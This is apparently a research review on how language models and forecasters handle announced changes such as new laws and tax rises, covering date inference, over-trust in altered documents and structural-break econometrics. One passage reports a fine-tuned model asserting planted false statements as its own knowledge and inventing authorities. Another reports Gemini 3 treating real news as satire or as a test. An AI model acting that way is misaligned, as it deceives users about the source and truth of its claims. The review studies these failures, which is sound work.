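A fixed β worked much less well, correcting only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a parser that can identify the current value. An operator with such a parser could instead give the model that value directly, which worked better for two of the five models.

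This repair does not work on old values stored in the weights, because the context then contains no old tokens to take attention away from. The two cases interact, though. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform together. Seven small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had. The five also differ from the seven in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap. If it explains part of the gap, a model is most likely to choose the wrong passage when the change came after its training cutoff.

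### How a model works out today's date

Choosing between an old and a new rule often requires today's date, and a model has no clock. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured what year models assume when nobody tells them. They had models continue "In [year] there" and looked for the first year in which present or future verbs became more likely than past ones. Across 13 models without fine-tuning, that year was on average ten months away from the end of the training data. When the researchers asked fine-tuned models for the year directly, the answers were also within about a year of the cutoff. If a model assumes it is still the year of its cutoff, it will treat a rule that starts the following January as not yet in force, even years after that date.

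Operators usually supply the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. This changes what a model says about the date more than how it writes about time. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a small model trained to read the year from its system prompt. It named the stated year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7%. The much larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 100% and 53% on the same two measures. The test is severe because the stated years ran from 1900 to 2250, and the small model's tenses did match for 2029.

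Many open models come with a template that inserts the date automatically. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) reports that the templates of IBM's Granite and of Mistral do this only when the operator provides no system prompt, so an operator who writes one may remove the date without noticing. The date also affects answers that have nothing to do with it. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Overall accuracy moved by only about two points because most of the changes cancelled out. Including the date still seems worthwhile where answers depend on it, but operators should log the date with each answer.

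Without a date or a search tool, some models decline to discuss recent events and others answer anyway. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, refusal rates for events after the cutoff ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the fact-checking tests in *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o judged 70% of older claims correctly but only 49% of claims from after its cutoff. The errors include both real news judged false and false news judged real.

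Google's Gemini 3 is the best-known case of a model rejecting real news. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model on 17 November 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. It dismissed his evidence as trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

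Search did not always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 produced before its answers. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model found correct news reports and noted that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". In another case, it treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that somebody was testing it with an invented scenario. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a nonfiction newsletter about 2025 as fiction. These are users' anecdotes about one model and give no error rate. The February post also says the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main problem there was wasted reasoning.

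### False and misread announcements

A model that accepted every claimed change would avoid Gemini's mistake, but anyone could mislead it with a false announcement. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* tested this risk with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws repeal, extend or correct one another. Models answered first from memory, then with the genuine documents, and then with altered ones. The altered documents had different effective dates, exceptions or relations between two laws, or contained added distracting material. They suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The prompt allowed the models to ignore context that seemed misleading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

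| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 68 | 32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 63 | 93 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 98 | 14 |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Models that scored higher with the genuine documents dropped further with the altered ones. Even with only a fifth of the passages altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored 36%, below the 54% it reached with no documents.

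The study calls this over-trust, which is a little harsh because an altered effective date in an official-looking text looks just like a real amendment. A model that rejected it because it remembered a different date would also reject real amendments. Stricter reading of the text can catch only clumsy forgeries.

Learned knowledge gives a model only weak protection against false claims about recent events. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to judge false claims about events it did not know of and to name its basis for each verdict. The model reported no reliable basis for 108 of the 240 claims in the final set. General knowledge was enough for another 122, such as the claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. A model would plausibly also lack a reliable basis for judging a false start date for a real tax.

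Training a model to defer to its context can make false information in that context harder to notice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat statements in a marked part of the prompt as true. When given a false statement there, the model asserted it as its own knowledge, invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true fact as outdated. A user who saw only the answer would have no sign that the claim came from the prompt.

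The check therefore has to come from outside the text. Before a claimed change reaches the model, software can fetch the act from the official gazette by its number and compare its wording and effective date with the claim. If only a news page or a user's message supports the claim, the system can label it as unconfirmed. Such a check would stop forged dates like those in the EU test, though none of these studies measures how many errors it prevents in practice. The check also depends on complete official records, and the judges in Shah and colleagues' test did badly when the record had gaps.

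A model can still misread text from a genuine source. The German government's bill of March 2024 was authentic but not yet law, so a system that checked only where the text came from would have told tenants nine months too early that an email was enough. The software needs to pass on both the text and the stage the change has reached (proposed, adopted, published or in force).

### Prompts and data formats that help

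The most effective format in these tests states the current position without its history. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 9 to 40 correct answers out of 40. For a legal question, this means giving the model only the version of the law that applies on the date of the facts.

If an outdated value has to stay in the context, labeling it as outdated helps. In some CICM dialogues, the user mentions an old preference again shortly before the question. Guo and colleagues reworded that mention to call the preference an earlier choice that was "no longer current". Accuracy rose from 12% to 63% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 80% to 99% for GPT-4o. When they instead left the mention unchanged and explained in the question that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 89% but Qwen's fell to 7%, possibly because the explanation drew attention to the old values. The label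 therefore belongs on the outdated text itself, and operators should test any general instruction on the model they use.

For most models in the Vietnamese study, a date worked better in the question than in the system prompt. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of 80 addresses. With reasoning on and "as of" plus the month and year at the start of the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The difference reflects the reasoning as well as the position of the date. Phan and Nguyen ran these comparisons once and had not planned them in advance, but software can easily add a date to each question.

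A record of a change can also include both the old and new values. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about software vulnerabilities, whose official descriptions often change. Each record contains an identifier, the old value, the new value and a summary of the difference. The system raised answer correctness from 0.49 to 0.76 and faithfulness to the retrieved text from 0.36 to 0.88. It also included better retrieval and a model fine-tuned to prefer the new values, so the record format's own contribution is unknown. Records of announced changes would also need the effective date, because the old value is correct until then.

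## What must be known to forecast a change before it happens

An AI system can look up and follow a law that raises a sugar tax, but it cannot learn from the law how much the higher tax will reduce sales. Econometricians call a regime change a structural break, and they have worked out what a forecaster would need to know to predict one.

### Six conditions

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list six conditions for success:

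1. The break is predictable, which requires causes that precede it.
2. There is information relevant to predicting it.
3. That information is available when the forecaster makes the forecast.
4. The forecasting model uses the information.
5. The forecaster has a workable method for choosing the model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, with accurate measures of their uncertainty.

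Their example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. A release of tension in the earth's crust caused an undersea earthquake, which caused the tsunami, but nobody had the relevant information about the earthquake at the time. Sensors could have given warning of the wave once the earthquake had started, but such sensors then existed only in the Pacific. Where they are in place, forecasters can use a physical model to predict the time and place of impact within fairly narrow margins.

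Economic breaks are harder to forecast. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, some causes were visible, such as high leverage and subprime lending. Others, including massive off-balance-sheet loans, became known only later. Some were decisions nobody had made yet, such as letting Lehman Brothers go bankrupt.

### Regular forces and the causes of sudden shifts

Castle and colleagues divide the relevant information into two sets. The first, J, contains the regular forces that conventional models use. For the amount of money people hold, these are incomes, prices, interest rates and their past values. The second, K, contains the causes of sudden shifts, such as new laws, inventions or wars. In simplified notation,

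expected outcome = h₀(J) + h₁(K).

Here h₀ is a stable relation, and h₁ is a term that is usually zero but jumps when something in K shifts the average. A model that uses only J can get h₀ exactly right and still miss the whole jump.

Their economic example is a British law, which they call the Banking Act of 1984, that legalised interest on sight deposits (money that customers can withdraw without notice). Until then, people who kept money in these accounts gave up the interest they could have earned elsewhere. Once the accounts paid interest, holding money cost less, so people held more of it at the same incomes, prices and market interest rates. The law belongs to K, but it affected money holdings through the interest rate on sight deposits, which belongs to J.

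Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, fitted an equation for M1, a narrow measure of the money supply, to data from before the law. Its forecasts failed drastically, with errors outside the 95% range even one quarter ahead. Refitting the equation with data up to 1989 halved the coefficient for how quickly money holdings return to their long-run level, from 0.10 to 0.05. The refitted equation tracked the new data better, but only by weakening a long-run relation that had not changed. People still responded to the cost of holding money as before, but the equation measured that cost by an outside interest rate alone, so it did not capture the fall in cost.

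In Hendry and Ericsson (1990), *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money*, the British and American equations remain stable. For Britain, Hendry and Ericsson added a learning curve for the response to the new deposit rate and took its shape and parameters from earlier work on the United States. They did this years after the law, so it doesn't prove that anyone could have forecast the effect in 1984. But it suggests that such an estimate could come from a country that has already been through a similar change.

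### What an announcement supplies

An announced change largely meets the first three conditions. The law precedes its effects, its text states what will change, and anyone can read it before the effective date. Once the law gazette had published the German act, its readers knew of the cause before the effects arrived, as a tsunami warning centre does after an earthquake.

The main unknown is whether a bill will pass. Castle and colleagues mention prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as a possible source of early information. Such a market could supply the probability that the bill will pass.

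The fourth condition is the first that is hard to meet, because the model needs h₁, the size of the response, and announcements rarely state it. A model can learn the response from data only if the data include an earlier shift in the same cause, and the sales records in the sugar-tax example may not. Even a good estimate from past changes can mislead if people respond differently under the new policy, which is the Lucas critique. Castle and colleagues accept that when information has no history, forecasters may have to use it to adjust the forecast instead of including it as a variable in the model.

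The fifth condition, choosing the model, is also hard to meet without past examples of the change. Castle and colleagues favour software that searches automatically through large numbers of candidate variables, even more than there are observations. The search keeps variables that helped to explain the past, so it has no basis for keeping one that has never moved. For models that switch between regimes when a variable crosses a threshold, they say that the data must contain at least one past shift and that the response must then stay the same until the next one. A first-time change meets neither requirement, so the forecaster has to choose a model from theory or from experience elsewhere.

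The sixth condition is that the forecast must be accurate and have an honest margin of error. A forecaster can check a weather model against thousands of past days, but a new tax is introduced only once, so a forecast of its effects can't be checked in the same way. For economic breaks in general, Castle and colleagues expect margins of error to be very wide, with no reliable way to measure them.

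### The cost of ignoring a shift

A forecaster who cannot meet the last three conditions may prefer to leave the model alone, so it is worth working out what that costs. Suppose that a quantity y tends to return to an average level m. In each period it closes a fraction a of the gap, apart from random noise:

change in y = −a(y_prev − m) + noise.

This is a simple equilibrium-correction model, a class that includes most standard econometric models. Assume that the forecaster knows a and m exactly. On the effective date, the average moves from m to m*, which is a location shift. From then on,

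actual change = −a(y_prev − m*) + noise,

forecast change = −a(y_prev − m).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

forecast error = a(m* − m) + noise.

The term y_prev has dropped out, so the average error is the same in every period after the shift. If a = 0.5, m = 100 and m* = 80, the bias is 0.5 × (80 − 100) = −10, so outcomes fall 10 below the forecast on average. Even after y has settled at 80, the model keeps forecasting 90, because each forecast is still halfway between the last value and 100.

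*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016) derives the same result for systems of many variables. Castle, Clements and Hendry stress there that even a model that exactly matched the process behind the old data fails in this way after the shift. Other changes do much less harm. If a fell from 0.5 to 0.3 while m stayed at 100, y would be above 100 about as often as below it, and the errors would be larger but average zero. The first thing to estimate about an announced change is therefore the new average level.

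### Repairs that work only afterwards

Econometricians have developed robust forecasting devices, simple methods that recover quickly after a location shift without knowledge of its cause. One is to forecast that y will repeat its last value. Another is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. The table compares their average errors in the example, where y starts at 100, with those of a forecaster who replaces m in advance with a rough estimate of 85.

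| Period after the change | Average y | Unchanged model | Last value | Intercept correction | Mean set to 85 in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 85 | −10 | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | −10 | −1.3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 80.6 | −10 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.5 |

Neither intercept correction nor differencing helps in the first period, because both need an observation from after the change. Differencing forecasts from the latest changes in the data instead of from fixed averages. Once that observation is available, intercept correction removes the bias at once, but it carries one period's random noise into the next forecast. If the noise has variance σ², the corrected forecast has an error variance of 2σ². Castle and colleagues also found in 2008 that both methods double the error variance. In this one-variable example, differencing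 the fitted model gives exactly the same forecasts as intercept correction. Repeating the last value has a lower error variance here, 1.33σ².

Their 2016 overview compares such devices to insurance, with extra variance as the premium. The forecasts have this extra variance even when no shift occurs. With σ = 5, the unchanged model has an average squared error of 25 before the shift and 125 after it (the squared bias of 100 plus the variance of 25). With intercept correction, the average squared error is 50 before the shift and again from the second period after it. Intercept correction therefore reduces this error only when the bias exceeds σ.

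Simulations in the 2011 chapter match this arithmetic. In the main one, a new influence started to act on y, and the average of y gradually rose from 0 to 20. The unchanged model was wrong by about 4 in every period, while intercept correction brought the average error close to zero one period after the change. When the initial jump was only as large as the standard deviation of the noise, most methods did about equally well.

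Refitting the model to all the data worked badly, even when Castle and colleagues included the right new variable. That variable had no effect in the 94 periods before the change, so its estimated coefficient stayed near zero even though the true value had become 1. Fitting the model only to data from after the change gave the right value within a few periods, but in the first period there was no such data.

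### When a rough estimate is good enough

The derivation also shows how accurate an advance estimate has to be. If the forecaster replaces m with a guess g, the bias becomes a(m* − g). This is smaller than the bias from doing nothing whenever

|m* − g| < |m* − m|,

that is, whenever the guess misses the new average by less than the size of the shift. In the example, any guess between 60 and 100 qualifies. The forecaster only has to get the direction right and avoid predicting a shift more than twice as large as the real one. The noise makes no difference to this comparison because it affects both forecasts equally.

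Once data from after the change arrives, a guess must be more accurate to compete with the robust devices. The guess of 85 has an average squared error of 31 in every period, lower than that of either device in any of the five periods. A guess of 90, with an average squared error of 50, is more accurate than repeating the last value in the first two periods but less accurate from the third. A forecaster can therefore use the guess on the effective date, then revise it or switch to a robust device as evidence comes in.

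Advance estimates matter more when someone must commit to a plan before the effective date, as with an annual budget. Starting from 100, the unchanged model forecasts 100 for every future period. Its average errors grow from −10 to −15 to −17.5 and approach −20. Repeating the last value gives the same forecasts, and the intercept can't be corrected yet because no error has been observed. With the guess of 85, the errors start at −2.5 and never go beyond −5.

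All this assumes that the change takes effect. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing and would lower the average from 100 to 80, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 86. But the average will be either 80 or 100, so someone deciding how much stock to order may find a separate forecast for each outcome more useful.

### How well modelling breaks has worked

Evidence from real forecasts is less encouraging than the arithmetic. Castle and colleagues admitted in 2011 that they had "no positive and clear-cut economic examples to offer" of breaks forecast before they happened. They argued that the research was still worthwhile because the potential benefits were large, and noted that forecasts of volcanic eruptions had improved greatly over 50 years of sustained research.

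Models built to anticipate breaks had a poor record even under favourable conditions. In one simulation, Castle and colleagues generated data from a process that switches between regimes and fitted a model of the correct form. At the moment of a switch, this model forecast considerably better than simple linear models in some moderate cases, but the linear models did better when the breaks were large or frequent.

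Accounting for breaks that have already happened often gains little too. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, explain this as a trade-off. Old data biases the forecast after a break, but discarding it leaves few observations and so a noisier estimate. For a simple average of independent observations, with n₁ before a known break date and n₂ after it, discarding the old ones pays only if

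(size of the shift)² > σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The shift has to exceed one standard error of its estimate, which is about half the standard deviation of the data when there are 100 observations before the break and 4 after it. The threshold is higher when the forecaster also has to estimate the date of the break. According to *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, Pick's plain-language summary, it is about three standard errors for a break early in the data and remains above one for later breaks.

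Boot and Pick applied a test based on this trade-off to 130 monthly American economic series, using ten years of data for each forecast. With their simplest model, a standard test found a break in 22% of the samples, but their test found one that mattered for forecasting in only 10%. With a model that used six past values, the figures were 11% and 4%. Where the tests found breaks, acting only on those that mattered gave a lower average squared error than acting on every break the standard test found, by 5% with the first model and 7% with the second.

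Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tried to detect breaks as they happened. Their method tests for a break in every period and, after finding one, gradually shifts weight from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to recent data. The method improved forecasts only slightly on a large number of British and American series, and they preferred robust methods that do not require detecting breaks.

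Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 economic series and found that breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of them. No method was consistently best. Modelling the break process was important in many cases, but simple forecasts based on a moving window of recent data did well in many others.

The discouraging studies also mostly concern breaks that the forecaster had to find in the data. An announcement usually gives the date, which removes the delay in detecting the break and lowers Boot and Pick's threshold to one standard error. Eklund and colleagues accept that choosing the right data may help a lot when the date is known.

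But a date alone may not be enough. Castle and colleagues also examined a gradual shift in which the forecaster knew the starting date and shape but had to estimate the size and speed from the data. One period into the shift, the correctly specified model was no more accurate than the robust devices, and their accuracy was similar for several periods afterwards. The same limit would apply to a neural network that receives only the exact moment of a change. But this comparison starts only after the first new observation. Before the effective date, the robust devices have no data on the change, and an outside estimate of its size, such as one from a country that has already made the change, can be valuable even if it is rough.

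## How reactions to an announcement alter its effect

An estimate based on past changes, or on another country's experience, assumes that people will respond to the coming change as others did before. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the large economic models of the time gave no grounds for this assumption. Their equations describe how households and firms behave, such as how much they spend out of a given income. This behavior depends on what people expect, including from policy, so a change in policy also changes the equations. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

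### A coefficient that depends on policy

One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. Producers supply more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the relative price of their own goods. In simplified form, with invented numbers and with output in per cent above or below normal,

output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

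Suppose that under the old policy, inflation each year is 1 + 0.8 × last year's inflation, plus noise, which averages 5% in the long run. People have learned this pattern and form their expectations accordingly. Substituting their expectation into the equation gives

output = −0.5 + 0.5 × inflation − 0.4 × last year's inflation.

A model fitted to past data will find this second equation, and it will forecast well for as long as the policy lasts.

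Now the central bank announces that it will hold inflation at 2% from January, and everybody believes it. Expected inflation is then 2% regardless of last year's inflation, so the equation becomes output = −1 + 0.5 × inflation. The coefficient on last year's inflation changes from −0.4 to 0. If inflation was 5% last year and is 2% this year, the old equation forecasts output 1.5% below normal, but output is normal. From the second year on, the old equation forecasts output 0.3% below normal every year, but output stays normal.

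If nobody believes the announcement, people keep expecting 5%, and output falls 1.5% below normal in the first year, exactly as the old equation predicts. A forecaster therefore has to consider both what is announced and whether people believe it.

A structural coefficient is one that stays the same when policy changes. The 0.5 is structural because it describes how producers respond to a surprise, but the −0.4 is not, since it comes from multiplying that response by the 0.8 from the old policy. Even the 0.5 is structural only for some policy changes. In Lucas's full version, it would shrink if policy made the general price level more erratic, because producers would then assume that less of any price rise was specific to their own goods.

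The expected duration of a policy can matter as much as its size. Lucas examined a tax credit that refunds part of what firms spend on equipment. Earlier estimates had treated every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, its arrival would raise the amount of capital firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied, because firms would hurry to buy while the credit lasted. For a credit that was frequent but always short-lived, the increase was about seven times as much. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected somewhat lower ones with realistic delays. A model whose only input is the rate of the credit can't distinguish a temporary credit from a permanent one.

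Lucas was more hopeful about announced changes than about unannounced ones. He wrote that when people understand a change in advance, the standard forecast is "correctibly incorrect". Suppose a government promises a permanent supplement to incomes. Households that believe the promise raise their spending by the full amount at once, but an equation based on past incomes forecasts a gradual rise. A forecaster who knows that the supplement is permanent can correct the error. The correction is harder for a new kind of policy, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work out what firms had expected of the American tax credit of 1962. He also accepted that his critique matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts, since people often adapt slowly. One exception was an explicitly temporary income tax, because people recognise straight away that it will end.

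### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists have had trouble finding the critique's effects in real data. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. They also cite many studies that reject it for particular relations using tests of super exogeneity, which check whether an equation stays stable when the behaviour of a policy variable changes. Their own example is British money demand, which the previous section described as stable once the equation includes the interest paid on deposits.

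Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the Lucas critique holds by construction. Halfway through each run of 240 quarters, the central bank changed its rule for setting interest rates by roughly as much as the US Federal Reserve is thought to have changed its own. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model without expectations and tested whether its coefficients had changed. With 5,000 runs per case, the test found a change in 6% of runs in the median case and 15.8% in the highest, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The fitted coefficients also differed little in size, so the low detection rate was not due only to a weak test.

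Other economists blamed the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, found in a simulated economy that the super exogeneity test could not detect the critique's effects in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, pointed out that the usual tests assume the random noise has the same variance before and after a policy change, although the change alters the variance too. In their simulations, the usual test detected the change in the output equation 3% of the time and in the inflation equation 9% of the time. Correcting for unequal variance raised these figures to 17% and 45%. In American data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no break in output or inflation, but the corrected test found a break in output, dated to 1983, and one in inflation, dated to 1981.

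The two simulation studies disagree partly because they assume policy changes of different sizes. Estimates suggest that before 1980 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation. In these models, such a weak response allows more than one path of inflation that fits people's expectations. Lubik and Surico kept the weak response, but Rudebusch raised it to slightly more than one for one because his method required a stable economy. When Lubik and Surico simulated a milder change, from an adequate response to a stronger one, even their corrected test detected it in only 16% of runs for output and 23% for inflation. These results suggest that a fitted model may remain usable after a modest policy change but may not after a large one. The breaks in the American data are weaker evidence because more than monetary policy may have changed around 1980.

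Neither simulation covers announced changes. In both, the new rule takes people by surprise, so nobody can act before it starts.

### Effects before the effective date

Consumption taxes provide clearer evidence, because the public knows the size and date of the price rise in advance. Japan raised its tax from 3% to 5% on 1 April 1997, and the prices of taxed goods rose by just under 2% that month. Cashin (2017), in *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase*, used monthly survey data to estimate how much households would have spent without the change. Spending on durable goods, such as furniture, was 8% above that level in February and 23% above it in March. Spending on storable goods, such as toilet paper, was 9% higher in March. Spending on perishable food, restaurant meals and similar items was only 1.5% higher.

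In April, spending on durable and storable goods fell sharply, then returned to its earlier long-run level within a few months, so most of the visible reaction was a change in when people shopped. Cashin and Unayama estimate that the average household spent an extra 30,231 yen (about $302) in the quarter before the tax rise. They also estimate that announcing the rise in advance cost the government 26.5 billion yen in revenue, or 0.26% of that year's receipts from the tax, because people bought at the old rate.

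The same thing happened before the next rise, in April 2014. According to Cashin and Unayama's *The Impact of a Permanent Income Shock on Consumption*, people did not anticipate that rise until the prime minister announced it in October 2013. By the following March, Daiwa Institute of Research (2014) was reporting that last-minute demand had lifted output in the final quarter of 2013, especially for housing and durable goods. It expected purchases of less durable goods to follow just before the tax rose. A British government note, *Japan* (2014), reports that household spending in April, after the tax rose, was 4.6% lower than a year earlier, and that industrial production fell 2.5% from the month before.

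An announcement can also reduce consumption well before the effective date. In a model by Cashin and Unayama, a tax rise can make consumption fall twice, first when people learn that their money will buy less in future and again when prices go up. The first fall happens only if the loss of purchasing power outweighs the incentive to consume more while prices are low. Consumption here means using goods rather than buying them, so it can fall even while people stock up.

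Structural coefficients can sometimes predict such reactions. Cashin fitted a model of household behaviour to the Japanese data, including how costly it is to stockpile and how readily people shift consumption between periods to get a better price. The second, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, was only 0.13, so people moved their purchases much more than their consumption. Cashin then used the same coefficients to predict the response to New Zealand's tax rise from 10% to 12.5% in July 1989, which the government had also announced in advance. The predictions were similar to what households did. Cashin made this comparison long after the event and for only one other country, but it supports borrowing an estimate from a place that has already made a similar change.

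### When the data omits the news

Economists call advance knowledge of taxes and government spending fiscal foresight. Leeper, Richter and Walker (2010), in *Quantitative Effects of Fiscal Foresight*, divide the period in which people can act on this knowledge into two parts. The legislative lag runs from when a law is proposed to when it is signed, and the implementation lag runs from when it is enacted to when it takes effect.

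A forecaster's data often contains the tax rate but not announcements of changes to it. In the Japanese case, a table of monthly figures would show the tax rate at 3% in February and March 1997, as it had been since 1989, and a steep rise in sales of durable goods. Because nothing in the table explains the rise, a model has to treat it as noise or as the start of a trend.

If normal sales are 100, the February and March figures are 108 and 123. A model that extends the latest increase forecasts 138 for April. The robust devices from the previous section also fail, because repeating the last value and applying intercept correction to a model with a fixed average of 100 both give 123. Actual April sales fall below 100, so a model that ignored the surge would have come closer than any of these. Daiwa's forecasters avoided this mistake in 2014 because they knew about the tax and attributed the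 expected jump to last-minute demand.

The surge can also distort later estimates of the tax's effect. If April sales fell as far below normal as March sales were above it, they would be 77, which is 37% less than in March. A model trained on those two months would learn that a tax rise of two percentage points cuts durable sales by more than a third, although the lasting effect was close to zero. Comparing sales before people began to react with sales after they had finished gives a much better estimate. A model trained on many such tax rises might learn that a surge predicts a fall, but few countries change the rate often enough.

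What researchers find also depends on when people learn of a change. Leeper, Walker and Yang (2009) show in *Fiscal Foresight and Information Flows* that different assumptions about how news reaches people can reconcile conflicting results on anticipated tax changes. For example, a study of Japanese durables that began on the tax's effective date would show that the tax first reduced sales, but one that began in February would show that it first increased them.

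Cashin counted nearly 300 articles that mentioned the consumption tax in a single business newspaper in March 1997. A system that reads text could have found out why sales were rising, even though the reason was not in the sales figures.

### Changes that may not happen

Nobody could be sure that Japan's consumption tax would rise in April 1997 until the budget of 26 December 1996 settled the matter. The law of late 1994 had set the date but made the rise conditional on economic recovery. Parliament passed a further bill in June 1996, but the opposition then campaigned on a promise to postpone the rise and narrowly lost the election in October. Spending surged after the budget. It is hard to tell whether people had been waiting for certainty or simply had no reason to buy goods such as furniture a year early.

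If a change will take effect with probability *q*, the forecast is a mixture of two distributions:

P(y) = q × P(y if it takes effect) + (1 − q) × P(y if it does not).

In the previous section's example, with *q* = 0.7, the average forecast of 86 is typical of neither regime, because outcomes centre on 80 if the change takes effect and on 100 if it does not. If outcomes within each regime have a standard deviation of 2, fewer than 2% of all outcomes will fall between 84 and 88. A conventional 95% range around 86 would run from about 68 to 104, and most values in that range would almost never occur.

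The average can also lead to a poor decision. Suppose a shop has to order stock before it knows whether the change will happen, and demand will be either 80 or 100 units. The table shows the expected cost of three possible order sizes if each unsold unit costs 1.

| Units ordered | A missed sale costs 1 | A missed sale costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| 86 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

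Ordering 86 is never the cheapest choice. The shop should order 80 if missed sales cost little and 100 if they cost a lot, and it needs the two forecasts and the probability to work out which. A single average is still useful for some purposes, such as a budget that adds up many independent risks.

The average is even more misleading if the change might be delayed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the change takes effect on time, a 20% chance that it comes six months late and a 30% chance that it never comes. The average forecast is 90 for the first six months and 86 after that. This average falls twice, although the level itself would fall once or not at all. If an amendment might halve the tax rise, the forecast would need another branch with its own estimate of the effect.

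Even if the announced change does not happen, behaviour may differ from what it was under the old regime. If a government cancels a tax rise in the last week of March, households that have already stocked up will still buy less in April. In Lucas's tax-credit example, firms that know a credit might return want less capital in the years without one, because a future credit would make new equipment cheaper and so lower the value of what they already own. A forecaster who uses the average of the years before the announcement to predict what happens without the change will miss both effects.

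A forecasting system can handle much of this by reporting each possible outcome separately, with its probability and the date of the next decision that could change it. In Japan, a forecast made in September 1996 could have listed the October election as that decision, and one made in November could have listed the budget.

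## Telling a forecasting model when the change will come

Even when a change is certain and its date is fixed, its effect on people's behaviour may be unknown. A forecaster can still give the model the date. How much this helps depends on what other information the model has, such as data on earlier changes of the same kind.

### Event indicators

Businesses have long entered dates into forecasting software through event indicators, variables that equal 1 while an event lasts and 0 otherwise. Prophet, a widely used program from Facebook, has one for each kind of holiday or event. According to *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026), their combined effect at time t is

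h(t) = κ₁ × 1(t ∈ D₁) + κ₂ × 1(t ∈ D₂) + …

Here D₁ is the set of dates on which the first event occurs, 1(t ∈ D₁) equals 1 on those dates and 0 on all others, and κ₁ is the size of the event's effect. Prophet estimates each κ from the data, starting from a prior, a probability distribution that represents assumptions about κ made before using the data. The prior is centred on zero with variance ν², so an estimated effect stays small unless the data from past occurrences support a larger one.

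For a single event, the arithmetic is simple. If sales differed from a known normal level by d on average over n past occurrences, and the noise has variance σ², the estimate is

κ = d × nν² / (nν² + σ²).

With ν = 10, σ = 5 and d = −20, the estimate is −18.8 after four past occurrences and −16 after one. With no past occurrences the estimate is 0, so the central forecast is the same as if the user had never entered the event.

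*Mobility-based Traffic Forecasting in a Multimodal Transport System* (2024) explains that Prophet's users have to list an event's past dates as well as its future ones. Other programs have the same requirement. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes the forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, treats each day of a long holiday as a separate event and estimates its effect from the same day in earlier years. *NeuralProphet* (2021) lets users add indicators for the days before and after an event. These indicators could capture the rush to buy before a tax rise, but only if the data includes an earlier rise.

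Past events also have to resemble the new one. The model in *A flexible forecasting model for production systems* (2021) assumes that an event has the same effect every time. That is reasonable for Christmas but less so for Japan's consumption tax, which rose by two percentage points in 1997 and by three in 2014.

For a permanent change, the indicator switches to 1 on the effective date and stays there. Before that date, it is always 0, so the data contains no information about its coefficient.

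### Averaging over possible dates

Dudley and colleagues study whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can make better use of a date. Their model receives pairs of inputs and outcomes in its context and predicts the next outcome. The relation between them changes once:

y_i = w₁·x_i + noise, for i ≤ n*

y_i = w₂·x_i + noise, for i > n*

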